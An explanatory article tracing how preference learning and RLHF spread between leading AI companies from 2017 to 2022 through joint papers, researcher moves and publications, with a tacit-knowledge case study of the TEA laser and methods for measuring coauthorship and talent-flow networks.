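# How joint papers and researcher moves spread safety techniques between AI companies

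## Safety techniques and the routes by which they spread

A small number of companies build the world's leading AI models. Each first trains a model to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Further training, called post-training, then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some of them. Although the companies compete for customers and staff and guard the details of their work, their methods for making models behave well are closely related, and many began in one or two research groups.

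Public documents suggest that AI companies guard some of their training methods but also use similar ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a public document about the model's training and tests, Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix". The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that scores AI developers on openness, lists Google's data acquisition methods as undisclosed. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi reported that Anthropic has built in countermeasures against rivals who would use its model for advanced machine-learning work. But Anthropic engages crowd workers for "preference selection", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among its safety measures. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model, describes training on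 human feedback as the traditional approach to tasks whose results are hard to check.

Five companies recur in this history. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Google formed it in 2023 by merging its Brain team with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, so older papers carry the name DeepMind alone. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and has spent heavily to recruit researchers from its rivals. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that gives its models away. It released V4's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them (DeepSeek, 2026).

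### Safety techniques, capability research and preference learning

A safety technique is a method meant to make an AI system behave as intended, or to check whether it does. Training a model to refuse requests for weapon designs is an example of the first. An example of the second is a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many features so that people can interpret them. Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Because both definitions depend on purpose, the same method can count as both safety and capability work.

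Preference learning, the main case here, trains a model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. After many such choices, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The first model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. RLHF is appealing because people can often recognise a good answer when they could not write down a rule for producing one. In a later variant, AI feedback, a model guided by written principles makes the comparisons in place of people.

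Preference learning is not specific to safety. The people choosing between answers may prefer one because it is harmless, more accurate or nicer in tone. Google DeepMind mentions human-preference data in its general account of how it trained Gemini 3 Pro, and also lists learning from human feedback as a risk mitigation. Much of the same method can be used to improve capabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way of training models on mathematics and similar tasks that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, which gives a positive reward for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. A company may well have adopted preference learning because it made a chatbot more pleasant to use, and acquired a safety technique in the process.

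### Four routes between companies

Researchers at rival companies can write a paper together. Preference learning for modern neural networks began this way, with a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. A joint paper gives both companies the idea and the sequence of steps and settings that produced the result. The coauthors also see each other's code and data, and they pick up know-how that the paper leaves out. Joint papers are unusually good evidence of how a technique spread because the title page lists a date, names and employers. It does not show who did which part, or whether either employer went on to use the result.

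Researchers also often change employers. Axios, in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, described the leading laboratories as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem". Its recent examples included Noam Shazeer, who left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shares a Nobel Prize in Chemistry and left Google for Anthropic. Researchers who move bring mainly their skill and judgement, including their memory of what failed. They are supposed to leave data and code behind, but the boundary is contested. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information from prospective hires. Professional profiles, announcements and the affiliations on later papers provide evidence of moves. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the movement of AI workers between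 firms from a database of about 535 million employment records. Such records show where people went, but not what they taught their new colleagues.

A third route is publication, which requires no contact between companies. A company publishes a paper, sometimes with code, data or a trained model, and anyone can use what it releases. A paper alone explains the idea and part of the method. Working code supplies many details that a paper leaves vague, and released weights give others the trained model itself. Citations and licences record some of this use, but reading a paper leaves no record, and a company that keeps its training methods private can use a published technique for years without anyone outside knowing.

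Finally, companies can agree to exchange test results, datasets, descriptions of methods, or access to each other's models. In principle, they can share anything this way that they could share by the other routes, because they decide what to include. The public record is limited to what they choose to release, perhaps a joint statement or a list of members, and it may contain little detail about what they exchanged.

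Two companies may use similar methods because each developed them independently. Such parallel invention is common enough in science that it needs to be ruled out in each case before concluding that a technique spread from one company to another. It is most plausible when two groups face the same problem with the same tools, as AI companies largely do.

### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

The routes differ most in how well they carry tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down and that people learn by working with those who have it. The classic evidence comes from physics, in a study of the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser. This gas laser runs at about ordinary air pressure, where an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, two years after first running one in secret. For *The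 TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were building it. He then conducted interviews at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain. The laser was a good test of whether know-how had been transferred, because a laboratory's laser either worked or did not.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, and the sources included preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Four of the twelve links Collins mapped involved somebody moving for a longer stay. The teacher's experience also mattered. On two occasions, respondents described trying and failing to learn from someone who "had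 all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

One reason is that the people who could build the laser did not know which details mattered. A source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. Another British group used templates to file its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. Collins estimated that perhaps six months and £2,000 were lost through not knowing that a rough shape was enough.

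Rivalry between laboratories made it even harder for techniques to spread. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists let visitors in and answered their questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who did not know what to ask left without the information they needed. The British universities hardly helped one another, and Collins thought this was mostly because they felt they were competing. The only British laboratory that helped freely was a government defence establishment, which was so far ahead of the universities that it had little to lose.

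In a later study, Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, sorted what passes through personal contact into five kinds:

- Tricks that the owner conceals, or that a journal has no room for.
- Details that neither side mentions, because each is attending to different variables.
- Things one has to point at or demonstrate.
- Habits whose importance nobody has yet noticed.
- Abilities such as speaking grammatically, which people exercise without knowing how.

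The first two are easy to imagine in preference learning. A company might not share the instructions it gives to the people who compare answers, and a team might leave an adjustment out of a paper because its members had stopped thinking of the adjustment as a choice.

Personal contact can also spread confidence that a result is achievable. The 2001 study concerns Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal rings when struck, which nobody in the West could repeat for about 20 years. A Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and came home convinced the measurements were right, although they had not seen a high reading there either. They kept trying through months of failure and got one in June 1999, with a Moscow colleague in the room. A physicist described the same effect to Collins when discussing another laser: "Once you know it will go you can do it." If that holds for AI,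 even a paper with little detail is useful when it comes from a credible rival, because it gives other companies reason to believe the effort will be worthwhile.

The laser case applies only partly to software. Collins chose a new field with visible apparatus because it would show tacit knowledge well. He called it probably untypical for that reason, and granted that some laboratory might still succeed by working from publications. A company that downloads a working training program avoids many of the guesses that defeated the laser builders, and Collins counts "turnkey" packaging among the ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. But the program doesn't supply the judgement needed to decide which comparisons to collect, how to instruct the people making them, and when a rising reward score has stopped meaning better answers. The laser case is probably still a fair guide to that part of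 preference learning.

A firm that cannot learn a skill from published work can hire someone who has it, which management scholars call learning by hiring. In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied the patents of engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. They found knowledge transfer more likely when the hiring firm was less tied to its past technical path, when the engineer's expertise was distant from the firm's own, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technologies. Hiring therefore seems to help most with things a firm does not already do. Even then, a new hire may change little if the company's existing practices fit together so closely that employees are reluctant to give them up, as Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge* points out. The researcher's old employer can also gain, since former colleagues stay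 in touch. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* reports knowledge flowing back in this way among semiconductor firms.

### Four stages of adoption

Saying that a company "has" a safety technique can mean at least four things, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

| Stage | Inside the company | What an outsider may see |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Researchers have read or heard about the technique | A citation or a talk; often nothing |
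| Testing | A team tries it on a model | A research paper, if the team publishes |
| Using | The company trains or checks a released product with it | A system card, model card or technical report |
| Relying | The company could not justify the release without it | Rarely anything direct |

The gap between the first stage and the third can be long even when everyone is eager to adopt a technique. Most British laser scientists learned of the TEA laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, and eighteen months later some of their laboratories were still struggling to build one. For AI companies, the adoption lag is the time between a technique's first publication and its first documented use at another company. This measure overstates the delay when a company used a technique before disclosing it.

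Company documents vary in how strongly they show that a company uses preference learning. OpenAI says the training data for GPT-5.6 includes information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", which is compatible with preference learning but does not establish it. Anthropic's mention of preference selection is firmer evidence of use, although it concerns the company's models in general. Neither passage shows how much the company relies on the technique. The Gemini 3 Pro card does not show this either. It lists feedback training alongside dataset filtering, product-level safety filters and other measures, without indicating how much worse the model would behave if Google DeepMind removed any one of them.

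Companies also drop techniques, or change them until the old name no longer quite fits. For V4, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, which turns human annotations into a single score. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model being trained now judges answers itself against written rubrics, and the developers train its judging along with its answering. They still use a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek therefore abandoned the technique in 2026 if it is defined by the use of a reward model, but not if it includes any training signal that starts from human judgement.

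## How preference learning moved from a joint paper to three companies, 2017 to 2022

The preference learning that companies now use on language models goes back largely to one joint paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Its title page lists Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. The remaining author, Tom Brown, gives a personal email address and no employer. The six thank OpenAI and DeepMind for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration".

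Christiano and colleagues wanted to train programs on goals that nobody can write down. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually does more of whatever earned a high one. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for a well-scrambled egg, one of the paper's examples. A person could give the rewards, but a program may need thousands of hours of practice, which is far too much to watch. The researchers therefore had people judge a small sample of the practice and used a reward model to score the rest.

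"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) says that its algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that its way of questioning people closely follows Wilson and colleagues (2012). Those earlier systems handled small problems, with features researchers had designed by hand. The 2017 paper showed that the approach also works with deep neural networks, on much harder tasks and with a reasonable amount of human time.

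### The 2017 method, step by step

The method is a loop with four parts, which run at the same time:

1. The program plays a game or moves a simulated robot, and the system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the recordings.
2. A person watches both clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The system discards the pair if the person declines.
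3. The reward model learns to score each moment of play so that the clips people prefer get higher totals.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the program to earn high scores from the reward model, and the program's new behaviour supplies the next clips.

The scores have to predict choices. If the reward model gives the first clip a total of *a* and the second a total of *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is:

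exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Only the gap between the totals matters, so totals of 12 and 11 also give 73%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players.

Training adjusts the scores to make the predictions fit people's choices. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person preferred the first clip and 1.31 if they preferred the second, so a wrong prediction changes the scores more. Because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

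The method needed little human time. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then spent three to five seconds on each comparison. A simulated-robot task took 700 comparisons and an Atari game 5,500, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours of work. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

On the robot tasks, programs trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched those that had access to the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. Human feedback beat the standard method at Enduro, a driving game, because people tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. At Q*bert the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula, from 900 comparisons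 in under an hour.

In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the resulting program sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so rallies repeated endlessly. The reward model had learned from early behaviour, and its scores became unreliable once the program behaved differently. Each later team made its own decision about how often to ask people for new comparisons.

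### From video games to summaries, 2018 to 2020

In 2018, Leike, Legg and Amodei wrote a second joint paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, with Borja Ibarz and Tobias Pohlen of DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI. They had the program imitate recordings of expert players before it learned from human comparisons. Random play rarely reaches the interesting parts of a hard game, so early clips give people little to judge. In Montezuma's Revenge, comparisons alone produced no progress. The combined method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, and the demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

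The second paper also shows what carried over as the collaboration continued. Ibarz and colleagues gave their contractors the same instruction as in 2017, to judge only what they could see in the clip. But they dropped the 2017 method of choosing which pairs to ask people about, which was to train several reward models and pick the pairs on which the models disagreed most. That method had already hurt performance on some tasks in 2017, and Ibarz and colleagues found it slower than picking pairs at random and no better.

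OpenAI extended preference learning to language on its own. Christiano, Amodei, Brown and Irving all co-wrote *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which replaced the game-playing program with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. People saw four possible continuations of a passage and picked the best. After the model was retrained on 5,000 of these choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

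Language required one addition. A model that chases a high score can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to like. To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, so that the model trained on:

*r* − *β* × log(*p* / *q*)

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *p* is the probability of the text under the model in training, and *q* is its probability under the original model. If training has made a passage 20 times more likely, the logarithm is about 3, and with *β* at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 points. Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from papers by Jaques and colleagues, who had used it for music and dialogue. Anthropic and DeepMind later used it too.

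Preference learning worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The labellers, who made the comparisons, liked these summaries, perhaps because copied sentences are likely to be accurate and are quick to check. The researchers liked them less. OpenAI had hired the labellers through a company, Scale AI, and given them written instructions and about 100 worked examples. When choosing among four summaries, the labellers picked the same one as a researcher 46% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

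OpenAI's next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), addressed this problem directly. The team gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time on two-way choices, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). The raw figures for 2019 and 2020 are not comparable, because chance agreement is higher with two options than with four. But in 2019 labellers had agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with one another, and by 2020 the two rates were about the same.

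Training on human preferences improved the summaries as well. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also publicly released 64,832 of their comparisons.

### Anthropic's assistant, InstructGPT and Sparrow

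By December 2021 Amodei and Brown had left OpenAI and were publishing from Anthropic. The company's first paper on preference learning was *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). It tested the components needed to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, but did not yet do that training. Learning from rankings worked much better than imitation when answers varied in quality, as summaries do, but made little difference when answers were simply right or wrong, as when code passes or fails a test. One test set was the summary data OpenAI had released.

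The paper also defined an aligned AI as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Its list of contributions credits the idea to Amanda Askell, who had recently left OpenAI.

OpenAI published its InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in March 2022. Earlier papers had trained models for one task at a time. *Training language models* applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, using the wide range of requests that customers were sending it. Forty contractors, chosen with a screening test, wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked the model's own answers. OpenAI trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

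The labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On a standard test, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When prompted to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers, but it did no better on two tests of social bias. Its scores also fell on some standard language tests, though OpenAI greatly reduced the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. People later disputed whether RLHF results like these had sped up the race between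 companies.

Anthropic's own assistant followed in April. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had some crowdworkers ask the model for help and pick the more helpful of two replies. Others tried to provoke it into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The team retrained the assistant on new comparisons about once a week to avoid relying on stale judgements. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues advised treating this result with caution.

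In September 2022, DeepMind published *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* by Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, which describes Sparrow, an assistant that answers factual questions. The researchers wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", then showed people one rule at a time and asked them to trick the model into breaking it. They trained one reward model to predict which replies people preferred and another to detect broken rules. Sparrow could also search the web and show people the passage it relied on. When it gave evidence for an answer to a factual question, people judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. It broke a rule in 8% of the attempts to trick it.

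### Authors in common

The title pages connect all eight papers.

| Date | Company | What was new | Authors from earlier papers, and moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Comparisons train deep networks on games and simulated robots | Amodei and Brown later at Anthropic; Leike later at OpenAI |
| November 2018 | DeepMind and OpenAI | Expert demonstrations before the comparisons | Leike, Legg and Amodei from 2017; Irving later at DeepMind |
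| September 2019 | OpenAI | Language models; a penalty for drifting from the original model | Christiano, Amodei and Brown from 2017; Irving from 2018 |
| September 2020 | OpenAI | Close work with labellers; summaries that people preferred to human ones | Christiano, Amodei, Stiennon, Ziegler, Wu and Radford from 2019 |
| December 2021 | Anthropic | "Helpful, honest, and harmless"; much larger reward models | Amodei and Brown, from OpenAI |
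| March 2022 | OpenAI | One model for customers' requests of many kinds | Ouyang, Wu, Lowe and Christiano from 2020; Leike, from DeepMind; Askell, by then at Anthropic |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | Separate comparisons for harm; weekly retraining | Amodei, Brown and Askell, from OpenAI |
| September 2022 | DeepMind | A judgement for each rule; quoted evidence | Irving, from OpenAI |

A footnote on InstructGPT's title page marks 2 of the 20 authors, Askell and Christiano, as having done the work while at OpenAI. By publication, Askell had moved to Anthropic and Christiano to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Leike, who had published from DeepMind in 2017 and 2018, was one of the two team leads.

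Ideas also flowed back to OpenAI. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless, "using the language of" Anthropic's paper from three months earlier. They cite the paper, so publication is the documented route. But Leike and Jeff Wu, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, had commented on a draft of Anthropic's paper, and Askell and colleagues also thank Christiano for discussions. Askell had worked on InstructGPT too. The phrase could have reached OpenAI in any of these ways. DeepMind also adopted it, but Glaese and colleagues changed "honest" to "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly.

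Researchers at different companies kept exchanging drafts after Anthropic began competing with OpenAI. Bai and colleagues thank Christiano, Leike, Wu and Jacob Hilton, all InstructGPT authors, for feedback on the April paper. Glaese and colleagues thank Deep Ganguli, an author of both Anthropic papers, for comments on Sparrow. Commenters see a paper before it is public and can describe what went wrong in their own attempts, though how much any of these researchers said is unknown.

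### What people carried and what the papers already contained

Every company that trained a language assistant on human preferences in 2022 had at least one author who had worked on the method at a rival. Researchers may therefore have carried the method from company to company, but the evidence for this is much stronger for some of the three companies than for others.

OpenAI's case is the weakest evidence that researchers spread preference learning by changing companies. Leike came from DeepMind and helped lead InstructGPT, but OpenAI already had the technique when he arrived. InstructGPT's method follows OpenAI's own papers from 2019 and 2020, which he did not write. He may have brought judgement and ambition to the work, but author lists cannot show that.

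The founding of Anthropic is the best example of researchers bringing preference learning to a new company. A group of colleagues moved together, including Amodei, who co-wrote all four preference papers from 2017 to 2020, and Brown, who co-wrote two. According to the contributions list in the April 2022 paper, Amodei led the work to build and test the reinforcement learning infrastructure, and Brown led the engineering, including the design and stability of the reinforcement learning systems. Both worked on the parts where experience should matter most.

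Bai and colleagues write that they "do not have much experience applying RL techniques to large generative models", and that good performance depends on "a large variety of tweaks and tricks that require experimentation to identify". They ran into instability and expected to do better with practice. Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse, who built the training system, had not co-written any of the OpenAI papers. If Amodei and Brown brought tuning tricks from OpenAI, they did not bring everything the team needed.

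Skill with large models may have been the more valuable expertise to bring to Anthropic. Brown was lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Askell and colleagues say they trained Anthropic's models in much the same way as GPT-3. Preference learning depends on that skill more than the 2017 paper suggests. Bai and colleagues found that preference learning made small language models worse on a range of standard tests, while their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved or held steady. A team that could train only small models might well have concluded that the method was not worth using.

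Know-how about data collection seems the most likely to have moved with people, since so much of the work consists of dealing with other people. The written instructions were often public. Ziegler and colleagues printed theirs in an appendix, and Askell and colleagues put theirs online. But a paper could not pass on the months of answers in OpenAI's chat room that taught labellers what the researchers meant by a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues report that they answered labellers this way and how well it worked, but a reader would still have to work out the answers again for a new task.

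Anthropic did not copy OpenAI's procedure. Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and checked the quality of their writing rather than their judgments. The researchers hoped that varied data would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked set. They agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with OpenAI's results. People who knew OpenAI's approach well may have chosen to depart from it. The difference may also reflect who had moved to Anthropic, since Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Ryan Lowe, who had helped lead the 2020 summary paper, were still at OpenAI working on InstructGPT. Either way, Anthropic succeeded without reproducing the part of OpenAI's practice that would have been hardest to learn from a paper.

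The evidence that Irving brought preference learning to DeepMind is mixed. He had worked on the method at OpenAI in 2018 and 2019, including on the first paper to apply it to language models, and was one of Sparrow's three supervisors. The Sparrow paper credits him with work on web search, running the human studies, evaluation and writing, but credits other people with the reward models and reinforcement learning. DeepMind had also employed three of the 2017 paper's six authors, so it did not need Irving to learn the basic method. None of those three appears on Sparrow's title page. The acknowledgements mention Toby Pohlen, presumably the Tobias Pohlen of the 2018 paper, but for unrelated engineering.

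Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that their cycle of collecting comparisons and retraining follows Stiennon and colleagues, and they describe their use of reinforcement learning as similar to Anthropic's. They also built on GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that used human preferences to train a model to support its answers with quotations. Anthropic's April 2022 paper cites GopherCite, so DeepMind was applying preference learning to language models at about the same time as Anthropic, and months before Sparrow.

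Both companies took about two and a half years to adopt the method, counting from OpenAI's 2019 paper on language models. This was a long lag, since Ziegler and colleagues had released working code for the simpler form of the method, along with small trained models and some of the human labels. Some of the delay probably came from the need for large models, and some from doubt about whether the method was worth the trouble. The 2019 summaries, which mostly copied sentences, would not have persuaded many people. People who had seen the 2020 results from the inside had better reason to try, like the physicists who kept working on the sapphire measurement after visiting Moscow. Confidence that the method was worth trying was probably the most valuable thing Amodei and Brown took to Anthropic, but none of the eight papers mentions it.

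### Groups with no author in common

Similar work also appeared in groups that none of these authors had joined, which suggests that the method did not spread only through people. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier systems that used human feedback as a reward in dialogue (Jaques and colleagues, 2019), translation (Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018), turning sentences into formal queries (Lawrence and Riezler, 2018), and writing stories and reviews.

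The closest work is by Böhm and colleagues (2019), who trained a reward model on human ratings of about 2,500 news summaries and then used reinforcement learning to produce summaries that scored well. Ziegler and colleagues call it "concurrent work". Böhm and colleagues appear to have invented the main steps independently, although they used ratings instead of comparisons and worked on a smaller scale. A capable team that read the literature could therefore have developed these ideas. OpenAI itself relied on that literature for the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

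Google's LaMDA is a harder test, because it came from a large company that wanted the same kind of product. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, January 2022) described a conversational model with 137 billion parameters. None of its 60 authors had worked on any of the eight papers, and they solved the problem differently.

Google collected human judgements of its LaMDA model on a large scale. For safety alone, crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with the model, some of them attempts to make it misbehave, and other crowdworkers marked whether each reply broke any of a list of safety objectives. They rated replies one at a time, with "yes", "no" or "maybe", rather than choosing between two. LaMDA learned to predict these labels. For each user message, it produced several candidate replies, removed those it rated as unsafe, and ranked the rest by a formula that gave sensibleness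 three times the weight of specificity or interestingness. Thoppilan and colleagues also used the ratings to pick 800,000 good turns out of 2.5 million from existing dialogue, and trained the model to imitate them, a method called supervised fine-tuning. LaMDA's training used no reinforcement learning, a difference that Anthropic and DeepMind both note in their papers.

Google's method for LaMDA was similar to RLHF in that a model learned to predict human judgements and its predictions determined which answers a user saw. Google used the predictions to choose among replies LaMDA had already written and to select examples for it to copy, while the other companies used them as a reward during training. DeepMind did both with Sparrow, and Glaese and colleagues got their best results from reinforcement learning followed by a choice among eight candidate replies.

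LaMDA is thus consistent with the view that the method spread through people, but it is only one case, and there are other possible explanations. The team was building on Meena, an earlier Google chatbot that already generated several replies and picked one. The LaMDA paper also came out two months before InstructGPT, when preference learning's published successes with language were mostly in summarising. LaMDA does count against the idea that a technique spreads by itself within a corporate group. Researchers at Google-owned DeepMind had helped to write the 2017 paper, but more than four years later Google's own dialogue team was training its model in another way.

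## How the spread of a technique is measured

Anyone tracing how preference learning reached three companies can use papers to see who worked together, career histories to see who moved, and company documents to see roughly when each company began using the technique. All of these records have gaps, which cause the most trouble when someone combines them to judge whether a hire or a joint paper led a company to adopt the technique.

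### What title pages record

To study joint papers, a researcher chooses a set of papers and records the authors, employers and date from each title page. The researcher then builds a coauthorship network, a graph that links authors or institutions that have written a paper together. Choosing the papers involves judgement, because a hand-picked list reflects what its compilers think important, while a keyword search also catches papers that mention safety only in passing.

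Authors can be hard to count from the names on papers. One person may sign as both F. L. Wright and Frank Lloyd Wright, and two American mathematicians are both called Norman Lloyd Johnson. Newman, in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, built networks from large databases of scientific papers and could not determine exactly how many authors they contained, so he counted in two ways. He got 1.09 million authors in biomedicine by matching on surname and first initial, which tends to merge different people, and 1.52 million by matching on all initials, which tends to split one person into several.

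A study of ten AI companies can check authors' names by hand, but it is harder to establish where each author worked during the research. Papers often appear months after the work is done, by which time some authors have changed employers. Without the footnote about Askell on InstructGPT's title page, someone coding the data could easily record that paper as a collaboration between OpenAI and Anthropic. Fellowships also obscure affiliations, because programmes such as MATS pair newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, some of whom work at AI companies. If a fellow lists the university where they are a graduate student, work done under a company mentor may look academic.

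Author lists can also include people who contributed little, such as a senior manager listed as a courtesy. This honorary authorship creates links where little know-how passed. Newman notes that in very large collaborations, some coauthors have never met. Author lists also leave out people who comment on a rival's draft, as Leike and Wu did for Anthropic, because they appear only in the acknowledgements.

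### How much a joint paper counts

Because two authors of a short list probably worked together more closely than two authors of a long one, researchers usually give links different weights. One weight in use for AI safety papers is:

1 / √(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of authors. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues has six authors, so each pair of them gets a weight of 1/√5, or about 0.45. Newman's own weight, 1/(*n* − 1), would give each pair 0.2.

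The choice of rule affects how much large projects count. Under Newman's rule, an author's links from one paper always add up to 1, as if each author divided a fixed amount of attention among their coauthors. Under the square-root rule, they add up to √(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of authors. That is 2.2 for the 2017 paper, which has six authors, and 7.7 for the LaMDA paper, which has 60. Under both rules, two authors' link gets stronger with each paper they write together. Leike and Amodei wrote two six-author papers together, so their link is 0.89 under the square-root rule and 0.4 under Newman's.

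For institutions, one published weight is:

ln(1 + *a* × *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of authors from each institution, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 2017 paper has three authors from DeepMind and two from OpenAI, which gives ln 7, or 1.95. This count leaves out Tom Brown, who listed no employer. A coder who assigned Brown to OpenAI would get ln 10, or 2.30. The formula gives higher scores to balanced teams. Ten authors split evenly between two companies give 3.26, while nine from one company and one from the other give 2.30.

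### Betweenness centrality in a five-person network

Researchers can use betweenness centrality to find who connects otherwise separate groups. It scores each node by how often it lies on the shortest paths between other nodes.

In a hypothetical network of five researchers, A and B work at one company, D and E at another, and C at a university. A, B and C have all written papers with one another. C has also written with D, and D with E.

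C's score is the fraction of the six pairs not including C whose shortest paths run through C. A and B are coauthors, and so are D and E, so those two pairs are linked directly. The shortest paths for the other four pairs (A–D, A–E, B–D and B–E) all run through C, so C scores 4/6, or 0.67. D scores 3/6 because E can reach A, B and C only through D. A, B and E score zero.

Now suppose the coder had missed a paper by A and D. Adding that link lets A reach D and E without going through C. B can reach D and E equally quickly through A or C, so C gets half a point for each of those two pairs, and its score falls to 1/6, or 0.17. Leaving out one paper had made C's score four times as high. Rankings by betweenness in a small field can therefore depend heavily on which papers the researcher included.

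In a weighted network, the calculation needs distances instead of weights. Li and colleagues, who applied the same measure to moves between firms, divide one by the weight, so stronger links have shorter distances. A high score still shows only that someone was well placed to pass on a technique.

### Turning careers into a network of moves

Li and colleagues' study of 535 million employment records is a useful model of how to do this for careers. The records come from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm. They give each job's title, employer and dates, and sometimes a description. The method has four steps:

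1. Translate the text into English where necessary and search it for 213 terms related to AI. "RLHF" is on the list, as are "machine learning", "chatbot" and "semiconductor". One match is enough to classify a job as AI-related.
2. Put each person's jobs in order and find consecutive jobs at different parent companies.
3. Date each move by the year the new job began, and count it as an AI move if the job the person left was AI-related.
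4. Add up the moves from each company to each other company in each year.

In the network, the weight of an arrow from one company to another is the number of AI workers who moved in that direction. If three AI workers left Microsoft for Meta in one year and one went the other way, the arrow to Meta would have a weight of 3 and the arrow back would have a weight of 1.

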